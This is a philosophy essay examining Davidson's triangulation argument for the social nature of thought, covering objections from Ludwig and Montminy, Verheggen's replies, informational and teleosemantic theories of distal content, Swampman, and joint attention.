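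This is also why she thinks triangulation continues Davidson's earlier work on radical interpretation. Karla's interpreter had to know which of a scene's many features to write down as the condition *p*, and the principle of correspondence isn't enough to work out which one Karla has in mind. Verheggen concludes that the interpreter must triangulate with Karla in language rather than just watch her. In "Externalisms", Davidson describes radical interpretation as a triangle in which both creatures already have a language, but not the same one. In a later essay, Verheggen adds that an interpreter who projects her own meanings onto the speaker must already have solved the aspect problem for her own words, which she couldn't have done alone.

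Other readers, including Kathrin Glüer, Peter Pagin, and Lepore and Ludwig, think that Davidson first held that a speaker only had to be interpretable, and later changed his mind and held that someone must actually have interpreted her. Verheggen replies that Davidson never acknowledged such a change. His silence is weak evidence, since philosophers don't always announce when they change their minds. Her better argument is that the earlier theory left a gap that the later one fills.

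Verheggen's reading makes the account circular. For A and B to settle what "cow" applies to by discussing it, they must already mean something by other words. She accepts this but denies that the circle is vicious, because we still learn something from it about what a speaker needs in order to mean anything. That seems fair, and it fits Davidson's refusal to reduce meaning to something else. But it leaves the account unable to explain how the first speakers began. Davidson thought we lacked even the vocabulary to describe the stages between having no thoughts and having them.

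The choice of reading also affects which objections matter most. If locating content is a separate job, the shared cause has to do most of that job, and the argument faces a serious problem if A and B share too many causes. If Verheggen is right, speakers narrow down the causes by talking, so that objection is much weaker. But then the whole argument depends on the claim that a solitary creature could not have the idea of objective truth, which Davidson said he could not prove.

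## Whether a common cause picks out one object

Davidson's solution to the distance problem depends on the lines from two creatures crossing at one thing. This premise is easy to miss because examples like cows in fields make it look obvious. Ludwig's reconstruction of the argument includes it as a separate step, which says that when two creatures interact with each other and their surroundings, an observer can identify the common cause of their shared response from what he calls the basic facts. These are facts about what the creatures do and what affects them, described without assuming that either of them thinks or means anything. Ludwig argues that the basic facts do not identify any such cause.

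### Two people watching the news

Ludwig's example is two people who watch the news on an old television and make the same exclamation. Suppose the news is about a flood. Light from the screen reaches both viewers' eyes. A signal drives the electron beam that makes the screen glow, and the signal comes by cable or radio from a studio, which got its pictures from a camera beside a river. Traced back from the viewers, the two causal chains first meet at the screen, but the signal, the studio and the flood also caused both exclamations.

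The chain is easy to trace here because people built it. Ludwig thinks every case has such a chain, since whatever causes a common cause is itself a common cause. If two people see a cow because a farmer opened a gate, the opening of the gate also caused both their responses. Davidson had counted events from before cows existed among the possible causes of a single creature's thought. Ludwig points out that adding a second creature does not rule them out.

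Ludwig generalizes this point using physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can have been influenced only by events from which light could have reached it. These make up its past light cone, a region of space and time that widens the further back one goes. We pick out a causal chain, which is one line through this region, by treating everything else in the region as background. For example, we can trace the exclamation back to the studio if we hold the power supply and the weather fixed, or back to a power station if we hold the studio fixed. Ludwig concludes that two creatures' responses never have just one common cause.

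More than one candidate remains even if we instead require a cause that is present every time the creatures respond and absent when they don't. This requirement seems to eliminate the Big Bang, which is a cause of the viewers' silences as well as their exclamations, but not the signal or the studio. As Ludwig says, if the two watch the news every night, similar causal chains produce their similar responses every night.

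Davidson suggested in a late essay that the relevant cause is "the nearest mutual cause of the joint reaction". Ludwig answers that in the television case this would be the light just in front of the screen, which isn't what the viewers are exclaiming about. Davidson could object that different light reaches each viewer, but then the nearest shared cause is the glowing surface of the screen, and they aren't exclaiming about that either. If they watch in separate houses and talk by phone, the nearest shared cause is somewhere in the broadcasting network, so on Davidson's rule what they mean would depend on how the broadcast reaches them.

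If a word means the nearest cause that speakers share, its meaning can also depend on where they stand. Two people on the same side of a cow share its near flank, which is a closer cause than the whole animal. People on opposite sides share no visible surface, so the nearest cause they share may be the cow. But the meaning of "cow" presumably doesn't change when one of them walks around to the other side.

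Davidson has a fair reply to the television case, since he never claimed that people triangulate on everything they talk about. The viewers may have learned "flood" from water in front of them and now apply it to what they see on a screen. But the problem still arises in the first encounters, where the cow, its flank and the opening of the gate are all causes that the learner and the teacher share.

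Davidson may not have meant the shared cause to pick out the object by itself. In *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, James (2016) describes an exchange between Davidson and the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal, who took Davidson to hold that a word relates to the last common cause of what reaches the teacher and the learner. Føllesdal doubted that causality could single out objects. Davidson agreed that a causal theory of perception would fail, because perceiving something already involves thoughts that can be true or false. On James's reading, triangulation without language only makes objects available, and they become the definite subject of anyone's thoughts once the creatures can talk. This would make the television case much less damaging. But something else must then single out the cow, and James attributes much of this to the creatures' inborn sense of what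 is similar to what.

### Similarity and salience

Ludwig's deeper objection is about this sense of similarity. To find what regularly causes a response, an observer has to decide which causes are of the same kind, and she can't do that from the basic facts alone. Suppose A and B say "Cow" whenever they see a cow, but would also say it on seeing a horse at dusk or a good model of a cow. The kind *cow, or good model of a cow, or horse at dusk* then fits their responses better than the kind *cow* does. Ludwig argues that an observer limited to the basic facts can't reject this kind because it looks contrived to us. She needs only a rough law connecting things of the kind with the response.

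The responses raise the same problem, as Davidson saw with the solitary creature's grunts. If any grouping is allowed, even the Big Bang is a candidate again, under the description "a beginning of the universe that would lead to a cow standing here now". The test of regular presence seemed to rule it out only because we were grouping things by ordinary kinds.

People manage to interpret one another because they find some groupings natural. Davidson says this, and adds that "evolution had something to do with this". Ludwig agrees that this is how interpretation works but thinks, for two reasons, that Davidson isn't entitled to rely on it.

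The first is that what we find similar is a fact about our own minds. Davidson wanted the facts about meaning and thought to be recoverable from facts that include neither. Ludwig asks only that these basic facts, taken together, settle what a creature means, not that Davidson define meaning in other terms. If an interpreter must also draw on how things strike her, which she didn't learn by observing herself from outside, the basic facts don't settle what the creature means.

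What strikes people as similar may depend on how their brains are built, in which case physical facts would settle the matter after all. This doesn't help Davidson, because he held that the facts that fix meaning are available to an interpreter, and interpreters don't inspect brains. Quine's test with rewards and penalties looks more promising, because it reveals a subject's standards of similarity through his behaviour. But the experimenter still has to rely on her own sense of similarity to judge when the subject has made the same move again.

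Ludwig's second reason is that the interpreter must assume that she and the creature find the same things similar. There is good evidence for this with other people, but he sees no reason why it must be true of every possible thinker. Species differ in which colours, smells and sounds stand out to them. Creatures that evolved to track changes in magnetic fields might group the things around them in ways we would never notice.

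This second reason is mainly a doubt about whether we could attribute meanings correctly. Two such creatures could share a sense of which things are similar, triangulate on some feature of a magnetic field and mean something definite that no human could find out. To conclude that they mean nothing, we would have to assume that every interpreter could find out whatever a creature means. The first reason goes further, because if the basic facts leave open what a creature means, and nothing else could settle it, then there is no fact about what it means.

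### Stimulations originating from bananas

Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, grants Davidson the premise that Ludwig attacks. In his example, a castaway named Robinson says "banana" when he sees one. A second man, Friday, joins him on the island and starts to respond to bananas too. Montminy accepts that the banana causes both men's responses, while the stimulation that reaches Robinson (the pattern of light or other energy outside his body that triggers his senses) causes only Robinson's. He argues that even if the shared cause is unique, it doesn't follow that "banana" refers to it.

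He proposes a rival interpretation on which "banana" refers to stimulations that come from bananas. Light from a wax banana doesn't count, even if it is indistinguishable from light from a real one, because it didn't come from a banana.

The rest of Robinson's language has to change to match. The general recipe is to let each stimulation stand in for the thing it comes from. If *s* is a stimulation and *o*(*s*) is its origin, then a word that is ordinarily true of things of kind *F* is now true of *s* exactly when *o*(*s*) is *F*. Some examples:

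| Robinson's words | Ordinary interpretation | Rival interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "is a banana" | is a banana | originates from a banana |
| "is ripe" | is ripe | originates from something ripe |
| "collided with" | collided with | originates from something that collided with the origin of |
| "is the same thing as" | is the same thing as | has the same origin as |

"There is a banana" is true on the ordinary interpretation if a banana exists, and on the rival interpretation if a stimulation exists that originates from a banana. Such a stimulation can't exist without a banana. Conversely, Montminy argues, every banana is disposed to produce stimulations that could affect us, even behind a wall or inside a block of concrete. So the sentence is true in the same circumstances on both interpretations.

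The step about concrete is the weakest, because a disposition to produce a stimulation is not itself a stimulation. Montminy's definition avoids this problem by including stimulations that a banana would produce, but Robinson's word then refers to things that may never occur. Someone who dislikes this could choose different stand-ins, such as the region of space each banana occupies, and the rest of the recipe would work as before.

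Robinson accepts "This banana is ripe" in front of ripe bananas, and light can't be ripe, but this doesn't refute the rival interpretation, because the rival also changes the meaning of "is ripe". On the rival interpretation, the sentence is true of a stimulation *s* when *o*(*s*) is a ripe banana, which is just when the banana in front of Robinson is ripe. Counting also works, because of the last row of the table. A single banana gives off many stimulations, but they all have the same origin, so Robinson still counts one.

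Talk of the common cause fails for the same reason. Suppose Robinson says, to clarify, "I mean the common cause of Friday's response and mine." This doesn't rule out the stimulation, even though only the banana caused both responses, because "the common cause" also has to be interpreted. By the recipe, the phrase refers to a stimulation whose origin caused both responses, which is what "banana" refers to according to the rival. Montminy compares this to a banana colliding with an orange. The banana hits the orange, not the light, but that doesn't show what Robinson's sentence about the collision refers to. To use the banana's special causal role against the rival, we have to pick out the banana in our own words and assume that Robinson's words connect to it as ours do.

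Unlike Quine's stimulus meaning, Montminy's proposal allows speakers to be wrong. If "banana" applied to everything in its affirmative stimulus meaning, Robinson would be right to call a wax banana a banana. On Montminy's interpretation, he would be wrong, and he could also fail to recognize a real banana in poor light. Robinson and Friday can disagree too, because although each man's "this" refers to his own stimulation, both stimulations have the same origin. If Robinson says "This is a banana" and Friday says "This is not a banana", only one of them is right. The objections that Davidson and Greimann raised against the proximal theory therefore don't apply to Montminy's proposal.

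Davidson could fairly call this another distal theory, since bananas still determine which sentences are true. The scheme challenges the further claim that each word refers to one definite thing in the world, but it doesn't support the view that what happens at our sense organs makes our sentences true or false.

### What speakers can settle between them

One reply is that, by the principle of correspondence, Friday should interpret Robinson as talking about bananas because Friday himself responds to bananas. Montminy thinks this shows only how to match Robinson's words with Friday's. If Friday's "banana" could equally refer to stimulations from bananas, matching the two words doesn't settle what either refers to. He also rejects the argument that the ordinary interpretation is simpler. "Stimulation originating from a banana" is a longer phrase than "banana" in our language, but Robinson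 needs no extra words, thoughts or abilities for the rival interpretation to fit him.

The principle of correspondence is enough for Friday to attribute meanings to Robinson's words. With it, he can translate what Robinson says, predict what Robinson will do and learn from him where the bananas are. It is still in doubt whether anything makes one account of what they both refer to the correct one.

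Verheggen denies that distance is a real problem and adds that an interpreter never has to solve it, because an interpreter already takes herself and the speaker to be responding to the same things around them. This describes interpreters well, but it assumes that an interpreter's own thoughts are about things around her, and Montminy asks for a justification of that assumption.

Her answer to the aspect problem is more substantial. She points out that a definition won't fix which aspect of the scene a word is about. If we say that "table" applies to a piece of furniture, and not to a colour or a surface, we still need to know what fixes "piece of furniture". At some point, speakers must settle the use of a word by reference to things they can both perceive. Suppose Friday wonders whether "banana" means anything yellow. He holds up a lemon, and Robinson shakes his head. He holds up a green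 banana, and Robinson nods. Friday now knows that the word isn't about colour.

Ludwig describes a similar procedure as an application of John Stuart Mill's methods. The observer looks for what is present when the speaker uses the word and absent when he doesn't. Verheggen would say that Robinson and Friday do more than this, because they also agree on what the word applies to, as in the case of the mechanical mouse.

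Either way, the procedure works only if the speakers can find or describe a situation that fits one candidate and not the other. A lemon is such a case for yellowness and bananas, since it is yellow but isn't a banana. There is no such case for bananas and stimulations originating from bananas. If Friday asks, "Do you mean the banana itself, or the light coming from it?", Robinson will say that he means the banana itself. Under Montminy's recipe this answer is also true, because the reference of "the light coming from it" shifts along with that of every other term. Talking can therefore solve much of the aspect problem, but it can't rule out the interpretation on which Robinson is referring to stimulations.

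Ludwig argues that adding a second speaker rules out none of these rival interpretations. Suppose a strange interpretation fits everything Robinson does alone and everything he would do, including what he would say if a stranger arrived. Then a matching interpretation will fit Friday. The ordinary interpretations of the two men fit together when they meet, and Ludwig sees no reason why the strange ones shouldn't. Montminy's scheme supports his argument, because if both men's words refer to stimulations, their conversation makes as much sense as it does on the ordinary interpretations.

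In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen (2020) objects that Ludwig compares one creature with two from the viewpoint of an outside observer. She agrees that such an observer couldn't work out what either the lone creature or the pair meant. But she thinks the speakers have to fix their meanings themselves, and that "we can only tell the story from within". In a note, she says the observer's difficulty is purely epistemic. The pair may well have a language, but he would have to triangulate with them to find out what it is.

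This separates the two doubts and is a good answer to anyone who infers from an outsider's failure that the pair mean nothing. But it changes what triangulation explains, because speakers who select the cause by discussing it must already have thoughts and some meaningful words, as Verheggen accepts. Ludwig wanted to know what the presence of a second creature adds to the basic facts, and Verheggen replies that this is the wrong question. Her reply seems right if Davidson never hoped to settle meaning from such facts, but less satisfying if he did, as Ludwig thinks.

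### How much indeterminacy Davidson can accept

Montminy accepts the ambiguity. Davidson already agreed with Quine that nothing settles whether "banana" refers to bananas or to undetached parts of bananas, and he didn't conclude that nobody has thoughts. Montminy sees no reason to treat stimulations differently. Robinson also still knows what his own words mean, because if he says "'Banana' refers to bananas", he is right on either interpretation.

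Ludwig thinks Davidson can't appeal to indeterminacy in response to the ambiguity. If two speakers can have thoughts despite the ambiguity, then so can one, and communication isn't needed to fix the content of thought. Montminy accepts this consequence. He thinks the ambiguity has no solution for anyone, so it isn't a special problem for a solitary creature. Ludwig also argues that an appeal to indeterminacy needs limits. If every interpretation is acceptable, calling the result indeterminacy only protects the theory from evidence against it.

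Both interpretations in Montminy's scheme make each sentence true in the same circumstances, so nobody has to change what they say, expect or do, whichever one we choose. In the television case, the choice of object can change whether a sentence is true. Suppose the station shows last year's flood by mistake and a viewer says, "The river is flooding." Her sentence is false if it is about the river, but it may well be true if it is about the picture on the screen. An account of meaning that left this open would not settle whether she is mistaken, and Davidson wanted to explain how speakers can be mistaken. He can accept Montminy's indeterminacy about what single words refer to, but he needs some way to rule out the screen.

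Two people watching the film share the screen as well as the river, so the presence of a second viewer doesn't rule out that the first is talking about the screen. Her reaction to learning that the film is a year old is better evidence. If she takes her remark back, she was probably talking about the river. An interpreter still needs some shared sense of similarity to recognise this as a retraction, so Ludwig's objection about similarity remains. But the evidence comes from how she corrects herself, which she could do even if she had been watching alone.

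## Whether one creature could do it alone

Davidson would deny that a viewer who had always been alone could correct herself, because he thought such a person would have no beliefs to correct. Montminy's castaway Robinson is a test of this view, because he has always lived alone until Friday arrives. On Davidson's view, Robinson's word "banana" means nothing until he has triangulated with someone, however he came to say it.

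### Having triangulated and being able to

Davidson thinks that someone who grew up among other people can still think when alone, as Crusoe does after his shipwreck in Daniel Defoe's novel. The philosopher John Heil suggested that a thinker only needs to have interpreters available. Montminy replies that interpreters are no more available to Crusoe than to a castaway who has been alone all his life, so the difference in their ability to think has to come from their pasts.

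Montminy calls the resulting position the strong community view. It requires that a thinker has triangulated with someone and can still do so. The moderate community view requires only the ability to triangulate.

To choose between them, Montminy compares Robinson looking at a banana and saying "banana" before he has met Friday with Robinson doing exactly the same thing afterwards. On the strong view, Robinson is talking about a banana only in the second case. But Davidson doesn't claim that meeting Friday changes Robinson's psychology, for example by making him attend to fruit instead of light. Montminy sees no reason why a past meeting should by itself change what Robinson is talking about. If talking with Friday would show that Robinson responds to bananas, then he was responding to them all along. Montminy compares this with colour. Perhaps a surface is red only if normal observers would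 judge it red, but it can be red without anyone having looked at it.

The comparison assumes that the meeting would reveal what Robinson's word already applied to. On Verheggen's reading of Davidson, speakers settle what their words apply to by talking. Robinson may have had no fixed response to plantains, and he and Friday may decide together that "banana" covers them. The two moments then differ, because his word has a more definite use in the second. But the word would already have had a use in the first, and Robinson could also have found a plantain by himself and decided what to call it. Verheggen denies that a decision he made alone could set a standard he might later fail to meet.

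### Lines that cross without a second creature

In Davidson's triangle, the cow is where the lines from two creatures cross, but a single creature also has lines that cross. Robinson can see, smell, touch and taste a banana, and Montminy points out that these routes meet at only two points, the banana and Robinson's response. Ludwig suggests that a solitary creature can triangulate with herself by looking at a table, turning away and looking again, walking around it, or touching what she sees.

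Something similar happens within a single sense. When a friend walks towards us, her image on our retinas grows, but she doesn't seem to get bigger. A sheet of paper looks white in sunlight and in a dim room, though it reflects far more light in the sun. This is perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a fixed size or colour while the stimulation varies. Cohen, in *Perceptual Constancy*, points out that the signals reaching our senses depend on changing circumstances as well as on the things around us, so without constancy we would experience a flux of colours, shapes and sounds. Montminy mentions experiments suggesting that babies have some constancy at birth, so Robinson would not need company to acquire it.

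The American philosopher Fred Dretske used constancy to address the distance problem in 1981. His theory starts from a definition of information, which Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates. For a receiver who already knows *k*, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

> P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. Dretske sets aside remote possibilities, such as a prankster tampering with the gauge. Information also passes along causal chains. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries the information about the button too. So the definition alone doesn't solve the distance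 problem, because a listener's experience carries information about the button, the bell and his own eardrums.

Dretske rules out the button as what the listener hears by asking what would happen if a link in the causal chain broke. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes his example of a short circuit that makes the bell ring when nobody is at the door. The listener's experience still carries information about the bell but no longer about the button, which suggests that the listener hears the bell. But by the same test, the listener seems to hear the eardrums rather than the bell, because information about the bell arrives only through the eardrums.

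Dretske appealed here to constancy. Many different vibrations of the eardrum can produce the same experience of a ringing bell, so the experience doesn't carry information about which vibration occurred. A voltmeter lacks this flexibility because the voltage can move its pointer in only one way, so the pointer's position carries information about every step between the voltage and the pointer. Dretske thought this was why voltmeters have no beliefs.

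### The long disjunction

A defender of the proximal reading can accept all of this and combine the stimulations into one long disjunction. Let *R* be the response that Robinson has to bananas, and let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ be all the patterns of stimulation that can produce it. Then

> P(*p*ᵢ | *R*) < 1 for each single pattern, but P(*p*₁ or *p*₂ or … or *p*ₙ | *R*) = 1.

Robinson's response guarantees that one of the patterns occurred, but not which one. By Dretske's definition, the response therefore carries information about the disjunction of patterns as well as about the banana. In a comment on *Hearing eardrums*, Dan Ryder notes that the disjunction is the more reliable cause, since Robinson may also respond to a fake banana. Montminy makes the same reply to the argument from several senses. When Robinson groups bananas together, he also groups together all the sights, smells and textures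 that would prompt him to say "banana", and an extra sense only adds more items to that group.

Ryder points out that some ordinary concepts are disjunctive, so a list like this could be what someone is thinking about even if it seems contrived. "Jade", for example, covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The proximal candidate can also be a ratio rather than a list. Colour constancy may depend partly on ratios between the responses of cone cells in the retina, which stay nearly the same when the lighting changes.

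In 1986 Dretske gave a better answer, based on learning. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates it with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, either of which triggers the same internal state. The rat can also learn new signs of a snake, such as a smell, so the set of stimulations that trigger the state keeps changing. If the state represents the same thing throughout the rat's life, it can represent the snake but not any of these sets. Dretske admitted that this doesn't help with simpler organisms. For a bacterium that finds north using a single internal magnet, he saw no principled way to say that it represents anything as distant as north.

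Ryder has three objections. First, the list may be long, but it isn't infinite. Second, what the state represents may change as the animal learns, as people's concepts did when they distinguished mass from weight. Third, the list of every stimulation that the rat ever learns to use stays the same throughout its life. Garson's account of function offers a reply to the third objection. The mechanism common to the species evolved to respond to whatever signs a rat has learned to use, not to any one rat's list.

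Even this has a proximal description, "whatever stimulations the rat learns to treat alike", but that description can't explain why the rat would ever be wrong to treat something as a sign of snakes. Suppose the rat starts to flee from the smell of a harmless plant and later stops. The natural explanation is that the smell had nothing to do with snakes. To rule out this disjunction of stimulations, we have to explain, by referring to snakes, why some stimulations belong in it and others don't. Ryder asks how we could tell that the rat has corrected a mistake and hasn't just changed what its state represents. Learning alone doesn't answer this, so we also need to know what the state is for.

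### Biological function and Burge's alternative

Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on its biological function. Garson's example is a cluster of cells in a toad's midbrain that become active when a worm crawls past. In the philosopher Karen Neander's version, this activity represents worms, roughly, because the toad has a mechanism with the function of producing it in response to worms. But the mechanism detects worms by responding to worm-shaped images on the retina, so it also has the function of producing the activity in response to those images, and the distance problem returns.

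Neander prefers the more distant candidate, because the retinal image carries information about the worm and not the other way round. Peter Schulte objects by imagining an insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolve to snap at the insect when it is red. The insect's redness carries information about the potassium, so on Neander's rule the toad would see potassium, which she doesn't want to say.

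Schulte's *Perceptual representations* (2015) combined some of the philosopher Tyler Burge's ideas with teleosemantics. In 2018 he proposed three conditions for a perceptual state to represent something distal, none of which involves a second creature. First, a constancy mechanism must produce the state. Second, we choose the least disjunctive of the state's normal causes, which is meant to rule out the long list of stimulations. Third, if several causes are equally simple, we choose the nearest, so the toad sees a red speck and not potassium.

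Garson thinks the condition about disjunctions is ad hoc, because it simply stipulates that the list is not what the state represents. He prefers Dretske's account, which explains why some animals don't have this problem. The condition may also give the wrong result for colour, because a ratio between cone responses is fairly simple, while surfaces of many chemical kinds can look red. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, also uses colour constancy and the chemistry of colour to challenge Schulte's account.

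Burge doesn't reduce perception to biological function. He discusses his alternative in an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014). Animals ate, mated and found their way around before any of them could perceive in Burge's sense, and biologists explain these activities by referring to things in the environment. Burge argues that when perception evolved, it represented things of the same general sorts. Biologists' explanations make little use of stimulations of the sense organs or collections of undetached rabbit parts, so these are poor candidates for what animals perceive. The more specific kinds of things an animal perceives depend on what it can tell apart using its perceptual constancies. Burge thinks communication matters for some concepts, especially those we express in language, but he doesn't think perception requires it.

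He objects to teleosemantics because biological function is a matter of practical success, while perception is a matter of accuracy, and an animal can succeed without perceiving accurately. A nervous animal that takes every rustle for a predator may survive well despite being wrong most of the time.

Davidson is one of the four main targets of Burge's 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, according to a review of the book. Burge rejects the demand that a creature itself represent the conditions that make objective representation possible. He calls this demand "Individual Representationalism" and thinks it over-intellectualizes perception, according to *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*. Davidson makes such a demand when he requires anyone with beliefs to have the concept of objective truth. In *Review of Tyler Burge*, Schwarz writes that, on Burge's view, objective representation requires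 suitable causal relations to the environment but no linguistic capacities.

Davidson had asked Burge how we decide which of a perception's many causes is the normal one. The appeal to biology is a good answer, because a worm nourishes a toad and a retinal image doesn't, whatever an observer notices. This answer doesn't rule out Montminy's rival interpretation, on which "banana" refers to stimulations that come from bananas, since that interpretation reassigns the word "nourishes" as well. But the rival interpretation also fits Robinson and Friday after they meet, so it can't be a reason to require a second creature. Davidson still has his other argument, that a solitary creature could have no idea of being wrong.

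### Mistakes without company

That argument has two steps, and Montminy doubts both. The first is that a believer must have the concept of objective truth. Davidson supported this with the example of a man who is surprised to find his pocket empty. But an animal might be surprised in a simpler sense, by being startled as its belief changes. Montminy suggests that a believer need only be disposed to revise its beliefs appropriately when it perceives something new, whether or not it has the concept of a false belief. Davidson would probably answer that this description also fits the bird that leads people to honey, which he doesn't think has beliefs.

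Montminy disputes the second step, that only communication can supply this concept, by giving Robinson three ways to discover that he can be wrong. A stick half immersed in water looks bent to Robinson from one angle and straight from another, so at least one of these impressions must be wrong. He throws a stone into a pond where every stone has sunk before, but the pond has frozen and the stone bounces. He sees a horse in the distance that seems to have three legs, and imagines that it might seem to have four from somewhere else.

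Ludwig describes a similar case. Someone sees a man on a hillside, walks closer, and two minutes later finds a small withered tree where the man seemed to be. The two sightings conflict only because of other things she believes, such as that men don't turn into trees. To stay consistent, she has to give up one of her beliefs. Ludwig grants that she could do this without the concept of belief. But he argues that if she has the concept, she now has a use for it, just as an interpreter does when another speaker seems to be mistaken. Her earlier and later views of the hillside provide the two perspectives that Davidson thought required two people.

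Verheggen replies with the example of a solitary woman who regularly finds blackberries in a particular place and one day is frustrated to find none. She seems to have learned that her belief about the bush was false, but she could also conclude that she took a wrong turn and that this is another bush. Verheggen argues that nothing requires her to choose one conclusion over the other. Wherever she draws the line between a correct response and a mistaken one, it "will be right to her". If two people pick the berries and disagree about whether it is the same bush, neither can settle the matter just by saying so.

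Ludwig points out that wrong decisions have consequences. If the woman decides that she took a wrong turn, she can go back to the fork and take the other branch, where she may find only a cliff. Verheggen could say that the woman is free to reinterpret this too, but so are two people who agree. Davidson denied that agreement makes a crowd right. A solitary creature can also walk around a fake cow and take back the word, just as A did.

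Ludwig also objects that if the woman can wonder which bush this is, she must already be able to think. Verheggen replies that she assumes the woman has thoughts only to derive a contradiction. She argues that if the woman can't objectively settle a disagreement with herself, she can't have the concept of objectivity, and so can't have thoughts. This is a legitimate form of argument, but it relies on the inference that if nobody else has a say, whatever the woman decides is correct. That doesn't follow, because whether this is the same bush depends on where it is growing, not on what she decides.

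Verheggen's claim is more plausible when the woman has to decide how to use a word. Suppose the bush dies and a new shoot grows from its roots. She may call it the same bush today and a different one tomorrow, with nobody to object. A companion might notice the change. But she could notice it herself if she remembered what she had said or had cut a mark on a tree, and she and a companion could both forget. A second person makes lapses easier to catch but isn't the only way to catch them. What human infants need in order to learn the difference between right and wrong answers is a separate question, because another kind of creature might learn it differently.

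### Robin and Friday

To test what a second speaker adds, Ludwig imagines that a quantum fluke combines sand, sea water and coconuts on an island beach into an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, Robin, has never met anyone, but she behaves just as the original would have if someone had carried her to the island in her sleep. She seems to build a shelter and pick blackberries. When she finds a bush bare, she makes sounds like "Damn, I thought there were more berries here". She arranges rocks in the shape of the letters "HELP", and if a visitor came, she would greet him in what sounds like English. Ludwig describes all this without assuming that she means anything by it.

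On another island, a duplicate of the same person, Robin, appears on one side and a duplicate of her best friend, Friday, on the other. They live apart until they meet at a blackberry bush. Some time later they come to a bare bush, and Robin seems to say that they have been there before, because she recognises a rock shaped like a duck's head. Friday seems to reply that their bush was next to a rock shaped like a rabbit. Verheggen thinks this kind of disagreement makes the difference.

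Ludwig uses Robin and Friday to support his claim that adding a second speaker doesn't rule out any deviant interpretations. If a deviant interpretation fits Robin in isolation, a matching one fits Friday, and Ludwig expects both interpretations to keep fitting while Robin and Friday argue about the rocks.

That expectation is the least secure part of his case, and Ludwig puts it as a question. An interpretation of two people has to make sense of their conversation as well as of what each does separately. If Robin's word "bush" referred to one thing and Friday's to something unrelated, their argument about the rocks would make no sense. But Ludwig's deviant interpretations match each other, as they do in Montminy's scheme, and each already has to fit what its subject would say on meeting someone, so the meeting adds no new test. To reject his conclusion, one would have to show that two deviant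 interpretations can each fit everything their subject does and would say, yet fail to make sense of the conversation.

Verheggen objects that Ludwig's example of Robin begs the question, because he gives her sounds that anyone could interpret as English without explaining what about her made it possible for her to have a language. But Ludwig doesn't assume that Robin has a language. He assumes only that she behaves in a certain way, and asks what would change if someone else were there. The objection is fairer as a doubt about Robin's past, since she came into existence fully formed.

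### Swampman and the demand for a history

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and happening to create a physical replica of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman would talk as Davidson did, but Davidson denied that it would mean anything by its words or have any thoughts, because it lacked the right history of causal interaction with the world. Verheggen observes that Swampman is clearly interpretable. If so, Davidson can't have thought that being interpretable was enough to have a language.

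Several teleosemanticists also require a causal history. As *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains, they hold that a state has content only if a process such as natural selection has given the relevant structures their function. A replica produced by lightning fails this requirement because it has no ancestors and has learned nothing.

Swampman has no history with things or with people, and his lack of a history with things is enough to explain Davidson's verdict. Robinson, who has always lived alone, has eaten bananas for years and has sometimes been wrong about them. Someone can therefore deny that Swampman thinks and accept that Robinson does. Montminy notes that the moderate community view is compatible with requiring a history in an environment. Robin starts out like Swampman, but after a year of picking berries she has a history with berries, though on the first island she still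 has none with people. Davidson also thought that a computer would need the right kind of history to mean anything.

Ludwig doubts that having concepts requires a history. When we check which concepts someone has, he argues, we look at what she can do, not how she came to be able to do it. He allows that some of Robin's remarks would be neither true nor false, because they contain words that refer to particular things only through past dealings with them. If she seems to name a childhood friend, for example, the name refers to nobody she has known. It seems reasonable to require a history for thoughts about particular people and places. The case for requiring one for general concepts, such as the concept of a bush, depends on whether content comes from function.

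### The requirement that remains

Ludwig thinks Davidson could give up the claim that a thinker must have communicated with someone and keep almost everything else. The weaker thesis would be that a creature has thoughts and the concept of objectivity only if it is capable of speaking to others and interpreting them. Robinson could satisfy this condition before Friday arrives, and so could Robin if we credit her with a language. The weaker thesis also suits Davidson's method, because a radical interpreter wants to know how a speaker would respond in many situations, including ones that never occur, and a speaker who has always been alone can still have such dispositions.

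Even the weaker thesis needs an argument if it is to cover all thought. Ludwig accepts that if the idea of error were useful only in communication, any creature with that idea would have to be able to communicate. But the examples of the stick and the withered tree suggest that the idea has other uses. And if Burge is right, a toad can perceive a worm without being able to interpret anyone, though Davidson would not count this as thought.

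The thesis is most plausible for creatures that can put their own mistakes into words. If Robinson can say to himself, "I thought that was a man, but it's a tree", he can describe the same mistake in someone else. To recognise it in Friday, he would also need to work out what Friday's words mean, which he could do only if the two of them found enough of the same things similar. Friday can then teach him new words and point out mistakes he has missed, but Robinson didn't need Friday in order to think about bananas.

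## Shared attention in infants, robots and simulated agents

Psychologists can vary how much a child interacts with a speaker, and engineers can build learners that interact with nobody. Their results show how learners acquire word meanings, which is a different matter from what makes a word mean something. If a child learned words from a loudspeaker, for example, Davidson could reply that they meant nothing to her until she talked with someone. But his argument also relies on the claim that a second creature helps to single out what the first is responding to, and experiments can test that claim.

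### Joint attention and the circle of belief and meaning

The philosopher Ingar Brinck (2004), in *Joint attention, triangulation and radical interpretation*, argues that Davidson's triangulation faces a dilemma as a starting point for interpretation. If it only involves two creatures reacting to things and to each other, it can't explain how they converge on one aspect of a scene. If it requires each to think about the other's beliefs, it presupposes what the interpreter is trying to find out.

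Brinck doesn't think a shared sense of similarity is enough to solve this problem, because the interpreter has to know what the speaker is responding to on a particular occasion. A man who waves his hand may be greeting someone or cooling his face. To count two waves as the same response, the interpreter must already have some idea of what prompted each. Salience doesn't solve it either, since people with different expectations notice different things, and sometimes nothing stands out.

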